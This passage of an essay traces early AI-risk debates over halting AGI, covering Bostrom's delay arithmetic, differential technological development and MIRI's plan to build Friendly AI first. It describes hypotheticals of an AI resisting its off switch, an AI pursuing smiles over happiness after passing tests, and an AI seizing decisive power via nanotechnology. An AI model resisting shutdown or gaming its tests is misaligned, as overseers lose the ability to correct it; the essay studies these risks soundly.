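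By 2001 Yudkowsky was treating an AI's benevolence as something its programmers had to design, but he still wanted to press on. His views changed more in late 2002 when, according to his *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he looked back at his 1997 designs, understood what they would have done if built, and "knew I had to stop". He had accepted in principle that an AI project could fail, but hadn't really believed that it could kill him. He now thought the only safe rule was not to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe.

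He stopped only his own rush to write code. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who solved Friendliness before building AGI would probably lose the race. He also thought that someone working without a concrete AGI design would miss important problems. Another commenter answered that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Both had a point, since a project must win the race to prevent a disaster but may cause one itself if it is careless. Neither suggested slowing the other projects, which would have dealt with Legg's objection about the race.

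Yudkowsky also still felt a sense of urgency, though now because of what everyone else was doing rather than because he wanted the Singularity. In December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, but that humanity wasn't paying enough attention to support them and "Moore's Law goes on ticking".

All this comes from his own recollections, and he warned that he didn't trust his memory of his old reasoning. But the messages from 1999 and 2000 confirm that he was in a hurry.

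### Lives lost for each second of delay

Bostrom's 2003 paper begins with what looks like a very strong argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. He used an estimate that an advanced civilisation could get 10^42 computer operations per second from the resources of each star, or 10^55 in total. If simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations per second, that is enough to run 10^38 minds at once. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay in colonising the supercluster loses 10^38 possible lives, or about 10^29 per second.

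Readers who doubt that a simulated mind would be a person can use his lower figure. With 10 billion biological humans around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though the value of colonising space seems to favour speed above almost everything else. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now might delay colonisation by years or decades, so whether it happens matters far more than when. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

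He didn't show his calculation, but it can be reconstructed. Suppose the supercluster would support people for a billion years. A delay of 10 million years loses 1% of that time. Raising the probability that anyone gets there by one percentage point is worth at least 1% of the whole, which makes up for the delay. By the same calculation, a ten-year halt would be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by one part in a hundred million.

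This conclusion applies to total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible and count people who would otherwise never exist, provided they value the future almost as much as the present. If they discount future value by 1% a year, a ten-year delay loses about a tenth of it. If the chance of success was 80% before the halt, the halt would have to raise it to about 88% to be worthwhile. Bostrom said that his point about the enormous loss from delay could survive some discounting, but the case for a delay of 10 million years could not.

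For a total utilitarian who doesn't discount the future, the benefits of superintelligence give almost no reason to hurry, but they give an enormous reason to avoid a halt that makes extinction or a permanent end to technological progress even slightly more likely. Whether a ten-year halt is justified depends on whether it lowers or raises that risk, and a change of one part in a hundred million is enough to decide it. Bostrom's argument therefore can't settle whether to halt AI, but it does imply that impatience for the benefits isn't a good reason to reject a halt.

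At least some readers understood this at the time. Peter (2007), in a blog post also titled *Astronomical Waste*, took the paper to mean that philanthropy should go mainly towards preventing the extinction of intelligent life. The meaning of the phrase has since shifted in the same direction. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom coined it for the cost of expanding into space late, but writers now usually use it to mean the cost of never doing so.

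### If only people now alive count

The conclusion changes on a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view extinction is terrible because it cuts lives short, but the absence of people who are never born is not a further loss. In 2003 Bostrom estimated the loss at about 40 years of life for each of six billion people, and compared it to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease.

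He added that some people now alive might live long enough to share in the benefits of colonising space. He thought it unreasonable to put the chance below about 1%, given how badly people forecast technology. If those benefits are astronomically large, even a 1% chance of sharing in them is very valuable. So someone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of dying of old age before the technology arrives against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

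In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom again held that the person-affecting view favours speed, because nearly everyone now alive will die within a century unless something like superintelligence prevents it. But he ended the book by saying that reducing existential risk is humanity's principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective".

Twelve years later, Bostrom (2026) worked out the other perspective in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building AGI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If they survive its launch, they have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and live another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, it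 raises life expectancy for any *x* below about 97%, because (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is then greater than 40.

That threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. The model is also based only on average life expectancy. By that measure, killing 95% of people for certain would be acceptable if the other 5% then lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 70. Few people would agree, which suggests that life expectancy is a poor measure of whether such a gamble is acceptable.

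The 97% figure also comes from comparing launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. He recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

A rough calculation shows how much the person-affecting and total utilitarian views differ. About 620 million people, 7.5% of those now alive, would die during a ten-year halt. If AGI initially had a 20% risk of killing everyone, the halt would have to lower that risk to about 13% for the average living person to benefit. A total utilitarian would want the same halt if it lowered the risk by only one part in a hundred million. But a ten-year halt could be worthwhile even on the person-affecting view, if people used the time well.

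Bostrom says his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy, and a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says he left the impersonal perspective for future work. He lists ways a pause could backfire, including secret cheating and a hardware overhang, both familiar from the early debate. He also warns that pausing too early could make people unwilling to pause later, when it would do more good. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly favouring rushing ahead, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

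A developer may find the person-affecting argument attractive for selfish reasons. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who mainly want to save their own lives should accept a higher risk. A 60-year-old founder has less time to wait than a 20-year-old member of the public, who would share the risk without being asked.

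### Did hope decide the matter?

The best evidence that hopes for the Singularity influenced the case against halting AI comes from Yudkowsky himself. He wrote his 2001 chapter against relinquishment during the years when, as he later put it, he was constructing careful arguments for going ahead at full speed. He also admitted that he tested opponents' positions more severely than his own. Someone with that habit might well demand proof that a treaty would work but require much less evidence for a plan to build Friendly AI. Joy and Wilson, who weren't waiting for the Singularity, were more willing to consider prohibition, which is consistent with this explanation.

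But Yudkowsky still thought a halt was unworkable in his 2008 chapter, years after he no longer had a reason to hurry. People who weren't waiting for the Singularity also reached that view. Scherer, who was writing about liability for faulty products, doubted that anyone could police AI research.

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the broader charge that the drive to build AGI comes from a bundle of movements they call TESCREAL. The acronym runs from transhumanism to longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a top moral priority. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Time reports that the pair also link these ideologies to eugenics. They argue that people see no need to defend AGI as a goal because they already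 believe in the utopia it is supposed to bring.

Hopes for the Singularity are a good explanation of why the early community gave so little thought to never building AGI, but they do much less to show that the community was wrong about bans. Whether a treaty can be verified doesn't depend on the intellectual history of the people who doubt it. Torres's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* also traces both AI's boosters and its doomers to the same bundle of ideologies. If the same hopes produced both groups, hope alone can't explain why someone rejects a halt.

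People who believed in a glorious future also had more to lose from an accident than anyone else. Bostrom had been involved in organised transhumanism since the 1990s, yet was prepared to support force against a country that wouldn't accept temporary limits on nanotechnology. His hopes gave him a reason to want restraint with nanotechnology, and could have given him the same reason with AGI. Hope probably discouraged people from looking for a workable pause more than it convinced them that a permanent ban would fail. The early writers seldom asked what a ten-year delay would be worth, although Bostrom had published most of the necessary arithmetic in 2003.

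## Differential technological development

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, meaning "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies". He particularly wanted to accelerate technologies that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He reasoned that if a weapon and the defence against it will both arrive eventually, it matters a great deal which arrives first. The policy became the early AI risk community's main alternative to a halt.

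### From leaky bans to a safer order

Bostrom arrived at differential technological development by ruling out alternatives. He argued that even if bans don't fully work, people can still affect how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. They should therefore try to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones.

Nanotechnology was his main example. A destructive nanobot looked considerably easier to build than a defence against it, so by default the weapon would come first. If it came five years before the defence, and each of those years carried a 10% chance of a fatal attack, the chance of disaster would be about 41%. Cutting the gap to two years would reduce that to 19%, whether people delayed the weapon by three years or finished the defence three years sooner.

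In biotechnology, he wanted more research into vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and he wanted to delay the development of biological weapons as much as possible. He considered developments that help attackers and defenders equally to be neutral for security, unless they came from countries "we identify as responsible". In that case, he thought they were beneficial because they would increase those countries' lead over potential enemies. This exception is easy to abuse, since almost every government considers itself responsible.

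This reasoning is compatible with bans. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thought Bostrom had dismissed them too quickly. Locks on a house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen suggested that opponents of nuclear power had stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of reactor without a direct ban, by making them too expensive to develop. If the aim is to develop defences before the dangerous technology, a ban that lasts only ten years is enough when the defence takes eight years to develop.

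### Why Bostrom wanted superintelligence early

Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies to promote included superintelligence, because he thought it could advise people on policy. It would also speed up nanotechnology so much that the dangerous period between the arrival of nanobots and of defences against them would be shorter. He thought developing nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence, though it would make it much easier to upload human minds into computers. Some people might consider uploading a safer route to superintelligence than AI.

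Suppose nanotechnology and superintelligence each carry a 20% risk of extinction. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity survives both with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If superintelligence comes first and cuts the later risk from nanotechnology to 2%, the probability is 0.8 × 0.98, or about 78%. But rushing to build superintelligence first leaves less time to make it safe. If rushing raises its risk from 20% to 40%, humanity's chance of survival falls to about 59%, which is lower than if nanotechnology had come first. In this example, rushing is worthwhile only if the risk from superintelligence stays below about 35%.

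Nielsen also disputed the benefit, since a superintelligence might help people build destructive nanobots more than defences against them. He suspected that few people in 2024 would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development. In 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI, and he wondered how much such classifications simply reflect whichever danger people are hearing about.

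In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom still wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, but he distinguished two kinds of risk that affect how soon it should come. A "state risk", such as an asteroid impact, grows with the time humanity spends exposed to it. A "step risk" comes from making a particular transition, and waiting longer doesn't necessarily increase it. AGI is mostly a step risk, and preparation can reduce it.

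Suppose other dangers kill humanity with probability 0.1% a year, and AGI carries a 20% risk. Waiting ten years then adds about a 1% chance of extinction from those other dangers, which is worthwhile if the wait lowers the risk from AGI to about 19%. If the other dangers amount to 1% a year, the risk from AGI must fall to about 11.5%. The case for building superintelligence early therefore requires either very large risks from other sources or very slow progress on safety.

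### What became of slowing things down

Bostrom kept both halves of his definition but changed one word. In 2002 he wrote of retarding the "implementation" of dangerous technologies. In 2014 he replaced this with "development", and he used the new wording again in 2019. The later wording is, if anything, stricter, because people can develop a technology without using it.

In practice, the community worked almost entirely on speeding up safety. MIRI funded theoretical research and ran no campaign to slow AI research. Nielsen observes that people often shorten Bostrom's definition to something like working on defensive technologies in preference to offensive ones, which a researcher can do without slowing anybody else down. Most people who endorsed differential development neglected the half of it that called for slowing dangerous technologies. The neglect is understandable, since slowing a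 technology, unlike speeding one up, requires the cooperation of people who want it.

Bostrom also wanted people to pursue surveillance technology "as vigorously as possible", along with information technology and ways of enhancing human intelligence, partly because these could make regulation easier to enforce. He had thought people would evade bans partly because surveillance was limited, so better surveillance would make bans more practical and weaken the argument for doing without them. He acknowledged that dictators could misuse surveillance, and wanted the public to be able to monitor the agencies that use it. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

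### Differential intellectual progress

Much of what a safe AI required was knowledge rather than technology. Nobody knew which goals to give it, and faster computers would not solve that problem. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore widened the proposal to "differential intellectual progress", which prioritizes risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing progress. For AI, they wanted progress on the scientific, philosophical and technological problems of safety to outpace progress on capability.

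Their version also explains why ordinary AI research could be harmful even if nobody intended harm. *Differential Intellectual Progress*, a wiki entry, says that a Friendly AI requires both AGI and a theory of Friendliness, while AGI research alone might produce an unfriendly AI. General progress in AI brings both kinds of AI closer, but it removes the last obstacle to an unfriendly one while leaving the theory of Friendliness unfinished.

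Differential technological development concerns the relative speeds of safety and AGI research, so speeding up safety research alone could satisfy it. If safety is 40 years away and AGI is 35, safety would come first if its research took six years less or if AGI were delayed by six years. A small institute could hope to shorten the safety research.

Brian Tomasik, who works on reducing suffering, applied the idea to society as a whole in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He wanted philosophy, social science and institutions for cooperation to advance before technology did. He imagined medieval people developing technology so fast that they reached the verge of AGI. Their institutions would have improved too, but they would have missed the centuries of learning that slower development gave the real world. Effective Altruism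 Concepts' *Differential progress* describes differential intellectual progress similarly, as improving humanity's values and means of cooperation before any further rapid technological progress.

Tomasik did not want the cautious to slow down alone, since that would make them less likely to win the race. But he thought the world's overall speed mattered more than which country led. The United States tended to set the pace in military technology, so he thought a slower American programme would probably put less pressure on other countries to keep up.

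Paul Christiano, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, gave a more general reason for caring about the order of progress in his 2014 essay *On Progress and Prosperity*. He argued that material progress has limits, so a general speed-up today mostly brings humanity to the same end point a little sooner. Changing which kinds of progress come first can affect whether humanity gets there and what that end point is like. He considered differential progress about ten times as important as overall progress.

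A decade later, in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord asked what would happen if a burst of activity put every kind of progress a year ahead. He found that people would gain from reaching each improvement earlier if the date of humanity's end didn't change, but that the speed-up might do more harm than good if the end also came a year sooner. Since nobody knows which would happen, he suggested advancing some kinds of progress relative to others.

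### Technology coupling

Speeding up one technology often speeds up others. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology reliably leads to another, either because the second is a necessary step toward the first or because it is an obvious and tempting application of it. Someone who wants to promote a safe technology therefore has to consider what else is likely to come with it.

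Bostrom's main example was brain emulation. One reason to speed it up is that an emulated human might be easier to understand and trust than an AI written from scratch. But researchers would learn a lot about how brains work before they could emulate a whole one, and Bostrom thought this partial knowledge would probably allow someone to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's mechanisms without reproducing any particular person. Such an AI might lack human values and have a design that no one fully understood.

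Even if emulation succeeded, people would still have to deal with AI later. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition to machine intelligence, but he thought the overall effect was unclear because a second transition, from emulations to AI, would add its own risk.

Suppose going straight to AI carries a 30% risk. If emulation comes first, the initial transition carries a 10% risk and the later move to AI carries a 20% risk, because the emulations help make it safe. Humanity then has a 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, chance of surviving both transitions, slightly better than the 70% chance from going straight to AI. But suppose half of all attempts to hurry emulation would produce neuromorphic AI instead, with a 40% risk. The average risk from promoting emulation would be 34%, higher than the original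 30%, so it would be better not to promote emulation.

*Superintelligence 27* lists conditions that would instead favor promoting emulation. The case is stronger for someone who doubts that humans can solve the control problem (how to keep a superintelligence from acting against its makers' interests) and worries less about neuromorphic AI. It is also stronger if emulation and AI would arrive at about the same time anyway.

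Coupling is also a reason not to promote faster computers. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary, Bostrom gives several reasons besides the hardware overhang. Cheap computing could bring AGI sooner, let more groups enter a race to build it, and favour brute-force designs that are harder to understand. Tomasik questioned the last reason, because brain emulation also takes brute force and might be easier to control.

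### Would slower economic growth help?

If faster computers are dangerous, faster economic growth might be too, because it pays for them. In June 2013, Yudkowsky asked in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* whether slower growth would make Friendly AI more likely to come first.

He thought safety research was more serial than AGI research, meaning that more of its steps had to wait for earlier ones, so adding people would speed it up less. He expected Friendly AI to depend on a series of mathematical insights, each building on the last, whereas a careless team could cobble together an unfriendly AI from many separately developed parts. He also thought raw computing power would help more with building an unfriendly AI.

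Suppose safety research requires 20 years of serial work, plus another 10 years at normal effort that more people could shorten. AGI requires 35 years at normal effort, all of which more people could shorten. If growth increases the effort on both in the same proportion, the results are:

| Research effort | Safety ready after | AGI ready after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 40 years | 70 years |
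| Normal | 30 years | 35 years |
| 25% more | 28 years | 28 years |
| Double | 25 years | 17.5 years |

At normal effort, safety research finishes before AGI arrives. If effort doubles, AGI arrives first, even though safety research gets its full share of the extra people. The order reverses once effort is more than 25% above normal. If none of the work had to be done serially, proportional growth would never change the order, because it would shorten both timelines by the same factor.

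Yudkowsky asked whether a good person should take or avoid chances to speed up the economy when they happened to arise. He did not propose trying to slow it, which he thought would have little effect and could be risky. He had ideas for raising growth and considered publishing them, but was somewhat reluctant to promote changes that would make everyone worse off if they worked. This was a very mild form of slowing that affected only his own blog posts.

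Christiano replied that the argument relied on a long list of claims, none of them more than 50% likely, and that he put the probability of all of them being true below 1%. (Seven independent claims that are each 50% likely have about a 0.8% chance of all being true.) Yudkowsky answered that one can make almost any event look improbable by breaking one path to it into many steps and ignoring the other paths. He thought several of the steps were either unnecessary or much more likely than Christiano thought. But he accepted that the claim about serial work was the weakest part of the argument, and put its odds at between 2:1 and 4:1 in favour.

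The main difficulty for the worked example is that AGI may depend on better chips. A commenter on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* argued that chip research already had so much money that more would hardly speed it up, whereas safety research had very little. Suppose AGI has to wait 25 years for better chips, and only the other 10 years of work can go faster. Doubling the effort then brings AGI forward from 35 years to 30 and safety from 30 to 25, so safety still comes first. The answer therefore depends on which project has more serial work, and nobody had measured how much either has.

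A simpler argument for slow growth doesn't depend on serial work. A commenter on the forum post *Existential risk and economic growth* attributes it to Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to LessWrong. The argument is that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and gets less effort, so slower growth leaves people more time to correct the imbalance. This is plausible, but it assumes they would use the time that way.

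Economic growth is also a poor measure of how fast AI advances. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that basic research is a tiny part of the world economy, so other influences on it can easily outweigh growth. A cold war between the United States and China would make both countries poorer but could greatly speed up military AI research. Tomasik quoted this comment and added that slow growth could make AI arrive sooner if it caused such conflicts. He also thought the important question was how much wisdom people gain per unit of growth, which might be higher or lower when growth is fast. Overall, the argument gives a weak reason to prefer slower growth and a much better reason to avoid speeding up AI in particular.

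### Can anyone tell which work is which?

Sotala and Yampolskiy objected that nobody knows which kinds of progress to speed up and which to slow down. For example, better communication networks might give a dangerous AGI more machines to break into. But if the world will be thoroughly networked anyway by the time AGI arrives, further work on networks might make them harder to attack.

Seemingly harmless research can produce something dangerous. Bostrom described how Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally created a form of mousepox with 100% mortality. It also killed half of the vaccinated mice, and the researchers published their results openly. Someone sorting projects by risk beforehand would probably not have classified this one as dangerous.

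Nielsen saw a similar problem with technologies whose purpose is known. A missile shield defends the country that owns it, but it might also make that country more willing to strike first. Some people told him that brain-computer interfaces were obviously defensive because they could help humans keep up with AI, but the interfaces might also let companies or governments control people's minds. Nielsen thought it was reasonably clear whether many existing technologies reduce risk, as fire-resistant building materials do, but that the long-run effects of new ones were much harder to predict. He wanted independent evaluators with different backgrounds to re-examine such judgements regularly.

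What counts as protective also depends on what people value. Most altruists would count shelters that help civilisation recover from a disaster as protective. Tomasik thought that people who mainly want to reduce suffering should probably oppose them, because survivors might colonise space and spread suffering there.

Misclassifying projects can waste most of the effort. If a funder classifies projects correctly 60% of the time, and each mistake does as much harm as a correct choice does good, then five projects achieve about as much as one correct choice. Funding only the clear cases would be better, but many decisions about AI were not clear.

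A policy this flexible can also justify almost anything. People who want to build a dangerous technology can argue that building it early, while it is still weak, will make others take the danger seriously. Bostrom called this kind of reasoning "second-guessing", and both he and Tomasik were sceptical of it. Goertzel and Pitt's case for starting on AGI early relies partly on such reasoning.

### Safety research that brings AGI closer

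A project can be genuine safety research and still speed up AGI. Suppose safety is 40 years away and AGI is 35. A discovery that brings safety four years closer and AGI one year closer narrows the gap from five years to two, but one that brings safety two years closer and AGI four years closer widens it to seven. Whether a project helps depends on the difference between the two effects, so a researcher who looks only at the benefit to safety can easily mistake a harmful project for a helpful one.

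This was a particular concern for MIRI, because a theory of how an AI can improve itself without changing its goals might help anyone trying to build a self-improving AI. In the 2013 discussion, Wei Dai gave this as one reason to work first on giving an AI the right values, since that work would be less useful to someone building an unfriendly AI. He also thought the values problem was more philosophical, and that the world had far less untapped talent in philosophy than in technical subjects.

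In 2017, for example, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, partly as a step towards making AI do what people want. The method later helped turn language models into popular products, including ChatGPT, which brought a lot of money into AI. Christiano has argued that the method hastened AI only modestly and that harder safety research needed it as a foundation. Critics doubt both claims. The dispute is hard to settle because somebody else might have developed the method a year or two later.

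### How much could a small group change?

The early community was tiny, so it could do more to expand safety research than to slow AI research in general. Suppose 20 people work on safety and 10,000 on AI. Adding 20 safety researchers would double their field, while persuading 20 AI researchers to quit would shrink theirs by only 0.2%. Bostrom similarly argued that a million dollars in 2002 would have vastly increased research on existential risks, but the same sum spent on promoting world peace would have been "like a drop in the ocean".

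But doubling a very small field may not accomplish much. If making AGI safe takes 5,000 researcher-years, 20 researchers would need 250 years and 40 would need 125. A policy that depends on solving safety before AGI is built needs enough researchers to finish in time, and the field's growth rate is a poor measure of whether there are enough.

People who study and promote progress often object that nobody knows what the long-term future holds or can influence it in a controlled way, according to Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue*. This is a good objection to detailed plans for the order in which technologies are developed over a century, but a weaker one to funding research on a problem that AI developers will have to solve within a few decades.

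### The idea in 2025 and 2026

Recent writers have applied the idea to AI systems that can do some of the research themselves. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months. Defences might then have to be ready within months of a new weapon. AI could help develop them, but it would not necessarily help governments pass laws or negotiate treaties any faster, so Yudkowsky's worry about serial work would apply to politics as well as mathematics.

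Another Forethought paper from 2025, *AI Tools for Existential Security*, by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, proposes speeding up uses of AI that could help people survive the transition, such as tools for forecasting, negotiating agreements and automating safety research. Developers could bring these tools forward by collecting suitable training data or giving them more computing power. This is differential development within AI, whereas the early writers had mostly set AI capability against AI safety. The approach has a coupling problem, because a system that can automate safety research can probably automate capability research too.

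Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has promoted a related programme called "d/acc" since 2023. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. The programme mostly involves building protective technologies, such as better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. But in January 2025 he also discussed how governments could slow AI if those defences needed more time. He proposed developing the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

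Bostrom's 2026 recommendation, to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, also puts the delay near the end. It could be combined with his 2002 policy, which concerned the order in which several technologies are developed rather than the pace of one. Some safety research may be impossible until there is an AGI to study. If 3 of the 20 serial years of safety research in the worked example can begin only then, no head start can replace a pause at that point.

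## Building safe AI before anyone else

Research on AI safety helps only if the people who build the first AGI use it. Yudkowsky doubted that an ordinary AI project would, so he hoped a group that already took the danger seriously would build the first AGI. The plan suited people who had given up on stopping AGI, because it needed no treaty and nobody else's consent. But it required a small group to solve a very hard problem and finish before everyone else.

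### The first-mover effect

Yudkowsky (2008) thought the future might depend mainly on whichever mind first passed a key threshold of intelligence, which he called the first-mover effect. The threshold might be the point where an AI's improvements to itself become self-sustaining, or the ability to build advanced machinery quickly. In one scenario, an AI works out how to predict protein folding, orders proteins of its own design from laboratories, and has nanotechnology about a week later. An AI thinking a million times faster than a human would have the equivalent of over 19,000 years to think in that week, so a project a month behind would be far too late. Yudkowsky said this was only a scenario he had imagined, and that a smarter mind might find a better way.

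His example of how much a small lead can matter was our own species. Humans are only slightly ahead of chimpanzees by evolutionary standards, yet that lead gave them all the technology. The analogy is weaker for AI projects, because rivals can read each other's research and hire each other's engineers, which chimpanzees couldn't do with humans.

If the first AGI determines the outcome, a global political problem becomes a technical task for one group. Suppose 50 AGI projects each have a 90% chance of building a Friendly AI. If all of them have to succeed, humanity's chance is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If only the first one matters, it is 90%. Yudkowsky concluded that the first AI must be Friendly, and that someone had to succeed on the first try before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

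The plan's first premise is that AI will make a sharp jump in ability, so that the leader has no equals and can keep later projects from undoing its work. Its second is that people can solve the Friendliness problem in time. A sharp jump would make this harder, because researchers would have little chance to learn from weaker AIs and correct their mistakes.

Yudkowsky thought people should prepare for a sharp jump even if they were unsure one would happen. Plans for slow-growing AIs would fail catastrophically if a jump occurred. If it didn't, the work on getting the first AI right would still be useful, and people could try to make most AIs Friendly instead. This is a good reason to do the research but a weaker reason to build an AGI, since a project that turns out to lack a decisive lead has only added another competitor.

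He had also considered making humans smarter first and leaving the problem to them. He would have welcomed its success, but he refused to rely on it because it would fail if AI came first. His own plan had a similar weakness, because it would fail if unfriendly AI came before Friendly AI.

### Doubts that a small team could do it

Hanson argued against the idea of a decisive lead in November 2008, in posts reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and eventually becomes productive enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

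The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought that even a glimpse of modern software would not have saved it, because good tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

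Yudkowsky replied that the important difference was how quickly a competitor's output improves the competitor itself. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't. That is a reasonable answer for an AI that can rewrite itself, but the team must first build such an AI with ordinary human brains and tools. A sharp jump would benefit whoever reached the threshold, but it wouldn't make a small team more likely to reach it.

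Hanson also said that the best competitor pulls further ahead of the rest when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and that the gap shrinks when information leaks or competitors share standards. He advised people who feared that one competitor would dominate to encourage whatever narrows the gap, so that winning would matter less. Yudkowsky instead wanted to make sure the right people won.

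Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, doubted that the institute would avoid disaster even if it built AGI first. He imagined that it had built an AGI with an apparently airtight argument for its Friendliness, checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody has been able to test them. If he was right, a team with a 20% chance of building AGI first would have less than a 2% chance of doing so and avoiding disaster. He admitted that he had no tight argument for his 90% figure.

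Karnofsky preferred what he called a "tool" AI. Google Maps, for example, works out routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. He thought an AGI could work the same way, and could help people solve the Friendliness problem so well that earlier work on it would be worthless. The Singularity Institute concentrated on "agents", which carry out their own plans, so he thought its work would increase the risk if it had any effect.

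Some people had told Karnofsky that teams would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore Friendliness theory, and that security measures to stop them would be more useful. This answer supports restraint over a race, but it doesn't address a careful team that feels forced to hurry. Karnofsky also saw no achievements suggesting that the institute's staff could coordinate building a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had not been clearly answered in the institute's writing.

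### The plan in October 2013

In October 2013 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss their strategy. He brought Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in machine learning, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. According to MIRI's transcript (2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't handling the Friendliness problem and that he didn't expect this to change, so the mission was "just go do it".

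For the time being, this meant finding people who could map out the theoretical problems, raising money to pay them, and holding workshops. Yudkowsky didn't insist that MIRI build the AGI itself. But he had little hope that MIRI could go to some project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and give it results that would make its AI safe. He thought the builders would have to be far more worried than the people on any existing project, and to have worked with that level of concern from the start.

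They were nowhere near building anything. One problem Yudkowsky proposed was to design an AI that doesn't stop people from pressing its off switch. An AI whose goal is to stack red blocks has a reason to stop them, since it can't stack anything once it's off. Yudkowsky didn't know how to solve this, and Steinhardt thought other problems had to come first.

Steinhardt and Amodei also questioned whether developers had to design for safety from the ground up. Steinhardt thought the more safety research people did, the later in development they could apply it. Amodei pointed to vision systems, whose inner workings nobody fully understood, and doubted that such parts would make an AI dangerous. Yudkowsky was happy to put most such parts in a Friendly AI, but he worried about the parts that choose actions, especially actions that change the AI itself.

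His example was an AI that makes people happy because that is the only way it can make them smile. It passes 10,000 tests, becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly, and stops making people happy. Steinhardt and Amodei thought such a brittle AI would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, but its programmers had misunderstood its goal. An AI with false beliefs can notice its mistakes when its predictions fail, but no observation would show it that its goal is wrong. The reply is strong because it explains how an AI could be both very competent and very dangerous.

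Steinhardt expected companies to work on giving AIs the right goals anyway, since they would want AIs to do things that are hard to specify by hand. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in thirty years. Within four years, Amodei had co-written the 2017 paper on training AI with human judgements. That method may not work on a superintelligence, but Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about whether anyone else would try.

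The race also limited which designs MIRI took seriously. Yudkowsky thought an AI that answers questions without having goals might be possible, but that it would take another 50 years after people knew how to build a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser said MIRI would have many other approaches open to it if it could convince the whole world to stop and let it work in the safest, slowest way. Because they believed a halt was impossible, they had a reason to set aside designs that might have been safer.

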